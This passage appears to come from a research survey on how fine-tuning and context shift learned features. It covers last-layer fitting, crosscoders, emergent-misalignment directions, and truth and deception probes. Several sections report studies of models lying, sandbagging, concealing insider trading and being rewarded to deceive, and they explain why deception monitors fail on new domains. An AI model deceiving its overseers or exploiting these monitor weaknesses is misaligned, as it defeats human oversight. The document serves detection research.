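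Suppose a pretrained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures how cow-like an animal's head is and x₂ measures how cow-like its body is. The correct score is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained weights match it, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The fine-tuning pictures show only heads above a fence, so x₂ is always zero. If the features are frozen, the last layer learns to multiply the feature by v = 1, which also gives the correct score for pictures that show bodies.

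If full fine-tuning starts with v = 2, the scores are twice as large as they should be, so gradient descent lowers both v and b₁ until their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at 3, so training ends at v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55. Since b₂ is still 1, the network now computes x₁ + 1.82x₂, which weights heads correctly but gives bodies 82% too much weight. Stopping early would not help, because v never falls below 1.73.

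Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data contain directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning does worse on the shifted data than fitting only the last layer, at every point in training. They propose fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and the weights would not change.

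They tested the three methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat training only the last layer on just two of the shifted test sets, both of which closely replicate the original data. The gap between the two methods varied widely. After training on DomainNet's sketches, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the other styles, while training only the last layer scored 79.7%. On satellite images from new continents, full fine-tuning scored 32.0% and training only the last layer scored 36.6%.

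Fine-tuning moved the representations of animal photographs by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, such as brown bears when the only bears in the training set were black bears and sloth bears. Fitting the last layer first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The familiar images moved further, as the theory predicts, but only by about an eighth. The unfamiliar animals evidently share most of the directions that training changed, so fitting the last layer first may help mainly by reducing movement overall.

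### Robust fine-tuning of newer networks

Fitting the last layer first is no longer a dependable remedy. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros et al., 2025) compares it with newer methods on CLIP, which can classify pictures without fine-tuning by comparing each picture's representation with those of the class names (*zero-shot* classification). The table gives results on shifted data. For DomainNet, it shows accuracy averaged over the four training styles. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it shows macro-F1 scores, which give rare and common species equal weight.

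| Method | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Last layer only | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 60.0 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 |

On DomainNet, training only the last layer lowers accuracy by almost 8 points compared with zero-shot classification. Feature distortion cannot explain this loss, because the representation stays fixed. A last layer fitted to one style uses the features less well than a zero-shot classifier built from the class names.

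*GMixout* trains a random 10% of the weights for a while, averages the result with the previous weights, then repeats this with another random 10%. Both the averaging and the random selection matter. For networks trained on sketches, the same averaging without the random selection gave 68.3%, compared with 75.3% for the full method. On ImageNet, however, GMixout averaged 60.7% on four shifted test sets, barely above the 60.5% from training one fixed random selection of weights. Zero-shot classification scored 59.1% and full fine-tuning 56.5%.

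The older remedy, fitting the last layer before fine-tuning, is still useful for networks that cannot use class names. With DINO, a network pretrained on images alone, it reached 50.3% after training on DomainNet's photographs, compared with 38.4% for fitting the last layer alone. GMixout, which also started from a fitted last layer, reached 52.3%.

Preserving the pretrained features is not always best. On the iWildCam photographs, which CLIP handles poorly, every method that changed the network beat the zero-shot classifier by a wide margin.

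### Crosscoders

Accuracy does not show which features fine-tuning has changed, but a *crosscoder* can. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, so the models share one dictionary and there is no need to match latents between separate training runs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to compare the base version of the language model Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat.

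Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at the same layer. A single encoder takes both activation vectors and computes one strength f_j for each latent j. Each latent has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs the activations as

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b_chat

where the b terms are constant vectors. In the original version, training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty

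μ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, the penalty should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore sort the latents by the relative size of their directions:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Minder and colleagues call a latent *shared* if Δ_j is between 0.4 and 0.6, *base-only* if it is at most 0.1, and *chat-only* if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent looks like a concept that fine-tuning added.

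The penalty can make a concept that both models represent look exclusive to the fine-tuned model. If the concept is weaker in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

*Latent decoupling* can happen even if a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose a shared latent has strength 3 and two directions of length 1. Its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, leaving out the factor μ. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 3 and one direction of length 1. The reconstruction is the same, and the penalty is also 6, since 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder represents the concept as one that survived fine-tuning or as one that disappeared and another that was created.

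To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a chat-only latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, which exposes decoupling, and for the part it misses, which exposes shrinkage.

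The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the average number of latents active at once. This design favours a single latent for a shared concept, because two would count twice toward the limit. It labelled far fewer latents as chat-only, and most of those passed. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried.

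An intervention supported the correction. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's. For the first few words of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as all the latents together.

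Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, and others were active on different kinds of requests that the model refuses. But even a latent that passes the test may not represent a new concept, because fine-tuning may have made an old concept active on different inputs. A crosscoder can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

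### Finding small changes

Crosscoders can also miss a change completely. After narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, the two models' activations are nearly identical on most text. The few differences contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder spends its limited number of active latents on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

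‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) z‖²

The matrices W contain each model's directions, and z contains the strengths of the latents. The researchers reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and set these to zero in this term, so only the others can account for the difference. They also collect answers to general prompts from both models and run each answer through both models. This brings out differences without requiring the fine-tuning data, which they include by default when they have it.

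The ten test models had learned false facts, a secret word, harmful advice, or a love of cats through subliminal learning. For each one, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents whose directions were largest in the tuned model relative to the base model. They counted a success if adding or subtracting one of these directions changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the latent most fitted the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The best baseline, a crosscoder with designated shared latents, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four. (The paper's own list for one of the BatchTopK versions contains five.)

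The criterion leaves room for judgement. The subliminal-learning model counts as a success even though steering it on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and steering its base model produced talk of animals in general instead of cats. To check for false discoveries, the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, and no latent stood out. This test is easy because the difference between identical models is zero on every input, and comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be harder.

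Several of the directions recovered from the fine-tuned models had similar effects in their base models. One fine-tuned model had learned that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its base model normally contradicted this claim, but supported it when steered along the recovered direction. Steering along a direction recovered from the models trained on harmful advice likewise made their base models give harmful answers. So fine-tuning seems to have made the models use directions that their later layers could already respond to.

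### Do misaligned models share a direction?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Anna Soligo and colleagues then used differences between average activations to extract a misalignment direction from each of several models tuned on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which suggested that emergent misalignment takes much the same form inside a model whichever of these datasets it was tuned on.

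*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. An index of how far their activations had shifted in a common direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matched size and form.

Nadaf also looked for this structure in the model before fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answer after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference overlapped across four subjects, including code, with a score of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

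Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from that data altogether, not just generalisation to other topics. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it.

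Some of the attention heads that appear to contribute to misalignment are also shared across fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the same three kinds of advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five of 368 in all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original versions reduced misalignment in all three.

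| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the three shared heads between tuned models, the replacements had 59 to 119% of the original heads' average effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

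All three datasets in both studies consist of questions and bad advice, so the models may share a direction because their training data have the same format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by adding models trained on code. Some of their code datasets were rewritten versions of the advice and chat datasets. For example, a medical question became a request to write a function, with the same bad advice in the code. The "aesthetic" data express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

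| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Medical advice thus has more in common with chat about music than with the same medical advice written as code. In the Olmo model tuned on medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. The comparison did not include a random direction as a control, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction. The result still shows that removing a direction found in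 one misaligned model is not a safe way to correct another.

This is consistent with Nadaf's results. Nadaf found the reckless-speaker directions for code in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, but the three tuned models in the convergence test were all trained on advice. Training on code may use these directions less than training on advice does, even though the model already has them.

Format also affects how far the misalignment spreads. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over easily to a new subject if the task stays the same, but much less to a new task, even on a similar subject. For instance, a model trained to be a bad tutor remains a bad tutor in other subjects.

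The original model's representation helps predict which prompts fine-tuning will affect. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each of 822 prompts and the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They chose the best layer for each model and averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning. A monitor that detects the direction found in models trained on bad advice may work for other models trained on advice or chat, but miss a model misaligned by training on code.

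## Whether concept directions hold in new domains and contexts

A direction can also fail when the network stays fixed and only the text changes. The best-studied example is truthfulness in language models. Many researchers have looked for a *truth direction*, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. It could help detect lies, but only if it works on subjects and situations that its training data did not cover.

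### Fitting and testing a truth direction

The researcher averages the model's activations over the tokens of each statement, then fits a linear probe to separate statements known to be true from those known to be false. A simpler method subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Both methods give a vector w, and a new statement with average activation h gets the score w·h. Researchers usually report the probe's quality as an *AUROC*, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. To test whether w generalizes, the researcher fits the probe in one domain and scores statements from another without refitting.

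Tests of whether concept directions hold in new domains and contexts have given conflicting results. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, and Azizian and colleagues found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

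In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist. They argue that neither kind of result settles whether a general truth direction exists. Suppose one coordinate of the activations separates true from false in every domain, and a second does so only for geography, but with less noise. A probe trained on geography will rely mostly on the second and do badly on arithmetic, even though the general coordinate is still there. A probe that transfers well also does not rule out other directions that work in only one domain.

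### General and specific directions

They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with statements that were true or false by definition ("a triangle has three sides"), as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. They also built two datasets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science questions, then repeated each question after a supposed expert gave a preferred answer. A switch to the expert's answer counted as a lie. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

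Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, so a general direction exists. The pooled probe must detect something closer to whether a statement is honest in its context, rather than literal truth. The labels in the expectation-inverted data are the reverse of literal truth, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 there.

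To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another to what was left. Five rounds gave five perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. They then removed these directions, along with others shared by several domains, and fitted a separate probe to each domain. Each new probe was accurate in its own domain and close to chance elsewhere. In another test, they erased all the linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds were still perfect in their own domains but transferred only to some of the others, which suggests that some directions work in several domains but not all.

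### Predicting transfer from geometry

The cosine between two probe directions is a poor guide to whether one probe will work in the other's domain. Ying and colleagues instead weight it by the covariance of the activations in the test data, Σ:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a is the probe from the training domain and b is a probe fitted to the test domain. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of those scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

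Suppose the activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 9, 0.01 and 0.01 in the test data. One probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and the other (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. The weighted cosine is 9/9.09, or 0.99, because the two coordinates where their weights differ barely vary. If the variances were 0.01, 9 and 9, the ordinary cosine would still be 0.1, but the weighted one would be about 0.0001. Real activations resemble the first case because a few directions hold most of the variance. In these datasets, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions mattered much.

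Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, its R² was always above 0.95. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) independently checked the weighted cosine and found weaker results. When it compared probes for different kinds of lie in the same Llama model, the R² was 0.82 for the weighted cosine and 0.19 for the ordinary cosine. For directions built from different sets of role-play questions, the R² was 0.67 for the weighted cosine and 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

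They also explain why the measure works. If the probe for the test domain is nearly perfect, its scores are a good substitute for the true labels. The weighted cosine then measures how closely the first probe's scores follow the labels, which is almost the same as measuring its accuracy. The measure helps explain transfer failures but is less useful for predicting them, because fitting the second probe requires labelled examples from the test domain, and these could be used to test the first probe directly.

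### Steering and post-training

To test whether these directions influence the model's answers, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. Changes of this size would rarely change an answer.

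Most of the specific directions came from factual data, which also gave them an advantage on these questions. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. The experiment therefore shows that specific directions steer factual answers slightly better, but not that they would do so for other kinds of truthfulness.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with stronger regularization of the probes, so the size of the effect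 depends partly on how the probes are fitted. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the evidence so far shows only that the two occur together.

### What added context does

The text that precedes a statement can also change a truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they recorded the activations just before the model gave a true answer and just before it gave a false one, and took the difference as that statement's truth vector. They repeated this with a relevant passage in the prompt, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage.

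The vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and much more similar in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them stayed level or grew again, depending on the model and dataset. The angle was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it. The two prompts behind each vector differ in whether they ask the model to support or refute the statement, so the vectors may partly reflect that instruction. Still, steering along them reliably reversed the models' answers.

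Context can also reverse a direction completely. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. At a chosen point in a conversation, they appended a question with the answer "Yes" or "No" and recorded the activations at the answer. They fitted a factuality direction to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The margin is

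Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer]

summed over the questions. If the correct answers score higher, the margin is positive, and if the direction has reversed for those questions, it is negative.

In a first test, the user announced an "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers. After this short exchange, the margin turned negative even for basic science. The direction had apparently tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, since the two are the same without special instructions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by the real facts, to the training data and used the resulting direction in the rest of the study.

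They then replayed two prewritten conversations to the model. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant described the power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on each conversation's topic became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers to the topic questions also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% in the consciousness conversation and from 77.8% to 0% in the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

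A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect, so the reversal did not depend on replaying someone else's words. When two copies of a language model argued for and against their own consciousness, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the representation little, and a story about a conscious language model changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. These results fit the explanation that the representation follows the role the model is playing, because a lasting change in what the model represents as true would not switch back at the next speaker's turn.

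The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations because each needed its own questions. They also could not test the longer conversations on a second model family. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the topic questions unreliably even without a conversation.

Opposite-day training may have ruled out only one wrong interpretation of the direction. A model following the opposite-day instruction says false things on purpose, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation presents false claims as true. A direction for "true according to the current speaker" would match the facts in both kinds of training example and reverse in the chakra conversation. The reversal therefore does not mean that the model has stopped representing the facts.

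### When a probe's training labels fit two features

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either.

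Suppose a probe's score is w₁t + w₂p, where t is the truth and p is the prescribed answer, each coded as 1 or −1. With allies, p = t and the score is (w₁ + w₂)t, so probes with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give identical, perfect results on any number of examples. With rivals, p = −t and the score is (w₁ − w₂)t, so the first probe is always right and the second is always wrong.

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing the game well and instructed others to deceive rivals. The table shows how well last-layer probes ranked the true bit in conversations with rivals.

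| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies only | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovers the truth from the same activations, so the low score is not good evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

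Refitting a probe for every condition can cause the same confusion. Jayabahu gave an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. With a new probe trained on conversations with allies for each of 14 wordings, the AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the representation of truth. With one probe trained on a reference wording and left unchanged, the AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted and unchanged probes were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but their AUROCs on the same conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes.

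In the probe's training data, the prescribed answer is correlated with the label, just as grass is correlated with the label "cow" in the cow-and-grass problem. Like last-layer retraining, the remedy requires labelled examples that break the correlation, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have any.

A probe reused unchanged can do worse than one refitted to the new context. In a second version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A direction trained on both allies and rivals in the original game fell to an AUROC of 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. The original direction may have detected a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. Steering the rewarded Gemma model along the direction that recovers the truth made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is also little evidence that the model uses that direction.

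The game has one-character answers and clear labels, so it is uncertain how often this ambiguity explains failures in realistic settings. It could arise with the training method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, though. Their probe learns to tell whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception, and these labels match whether the model actually lied only if the model obeys. If the model never lies when told to be honest but lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, and the two instructions are used equally often, the labels are correct for only 80% of responses.

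In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard wording gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a wording about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Jayabahu does not claim that coinciding labels caused the low score, but one should check whether they did before concluding that the information is missing.

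### Varying the training text

The most direct way to make a probe more robust is to train it on data that varies whatever it might confuse with the target. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on clean text but performed far worse when the writing style changed. Adding text in several styles to the training data restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not been trained on. But new styles are an easier test than new kinds of lie. Kumar attributes the probes' failure to transfer between domains to the geometry of the representations.

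More variety does not automatically help. Natarajan and colleagues tried 57 pairs of prompts, and the pair that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC over ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset from a list of kinds of deception gave 0.797, but they chose using the test results, so this figure is biased upward. They recommend training separate probes for the kinds of deception an organisation expects. Ying and colleagues prefer to make the training data as diverse as possible, and warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected. These recommendations are compatible, because a targeted probe is useful only against lies that someone has anticipated.

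### Selecting a subspace

Another repair is to limit the directions the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing lies told by Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the top 100 *principal components* of the training activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a small set of them on which a probe would transfer.

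They first selected components using labels from the new domain, adding whichever one most improved the AUROC there. With only 8 to 15 components, and the probe's weights still fitted only to role-playing lies, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the ordinary probe had combined it badly. Keeping the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily brought no improvement.

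One method selects components without labels from the new domain. A language model receives the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describes the contrast, and rates how likely it is to hold in other settings. A probe on the 19 components with the best ratings reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the probe whose components were selected with those labels. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already did so well that the comparison was uninformative. The method has not yet been tested on other models or training sets.

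### Persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) build the subspace from role-play instead. They have a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. The average activation for each character is its *persona vector*. They compute the principal components of these vectors and train the deception probe only on each example's position along the first three. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the probe transferred better between most pairs of datasets but did somewhat worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

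Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on four larger models. They also added ten characters, some of whom deny knowing things they do know, and tried an even simpler detector, which subtracts the mean of the honest personas from the mean of the deceptive ones. The table shows the average AUROC at the middle layer after training on one dataset and testing on the others. For the single direction, the training data are used only to determine which end means "lie".

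| Model | Probe on all activations | Probe on three persona components | Single persona direction, extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.732 | 0.639 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.559 | 0.476 | 0.453 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.746 | 0.863 | 0.921 |

The original three-component method helped in two models and hurt in two. The single direction did better in three models but failed in Qwen, and getting Qwen to play its roles more convincingly did not fix this. The choice of layer also matters a lot. In Gemma, the same kind of direction scored 0.425 just three layers earlier. Even where the single direction ranks lies well, it can miss many of them. With a cutoff that flags 1% of honest answers, it caught 47% of the lies in Llama and 2% in Qwen.

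Persona directions can also pick up spurious features. In one dataset, the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and some of these denials are lies. On all of this data, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.912 in Llama. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the 190 responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The AUROC fell to 0.721, within the range random directions reached on the same responses, so the direction had mostly detected the wording of a denial on this dataset.

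To remove that cue, they built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identically worded responses, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the range for random directions. It was barely above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so this direction may reflect the kind of question rather than what the model knows.
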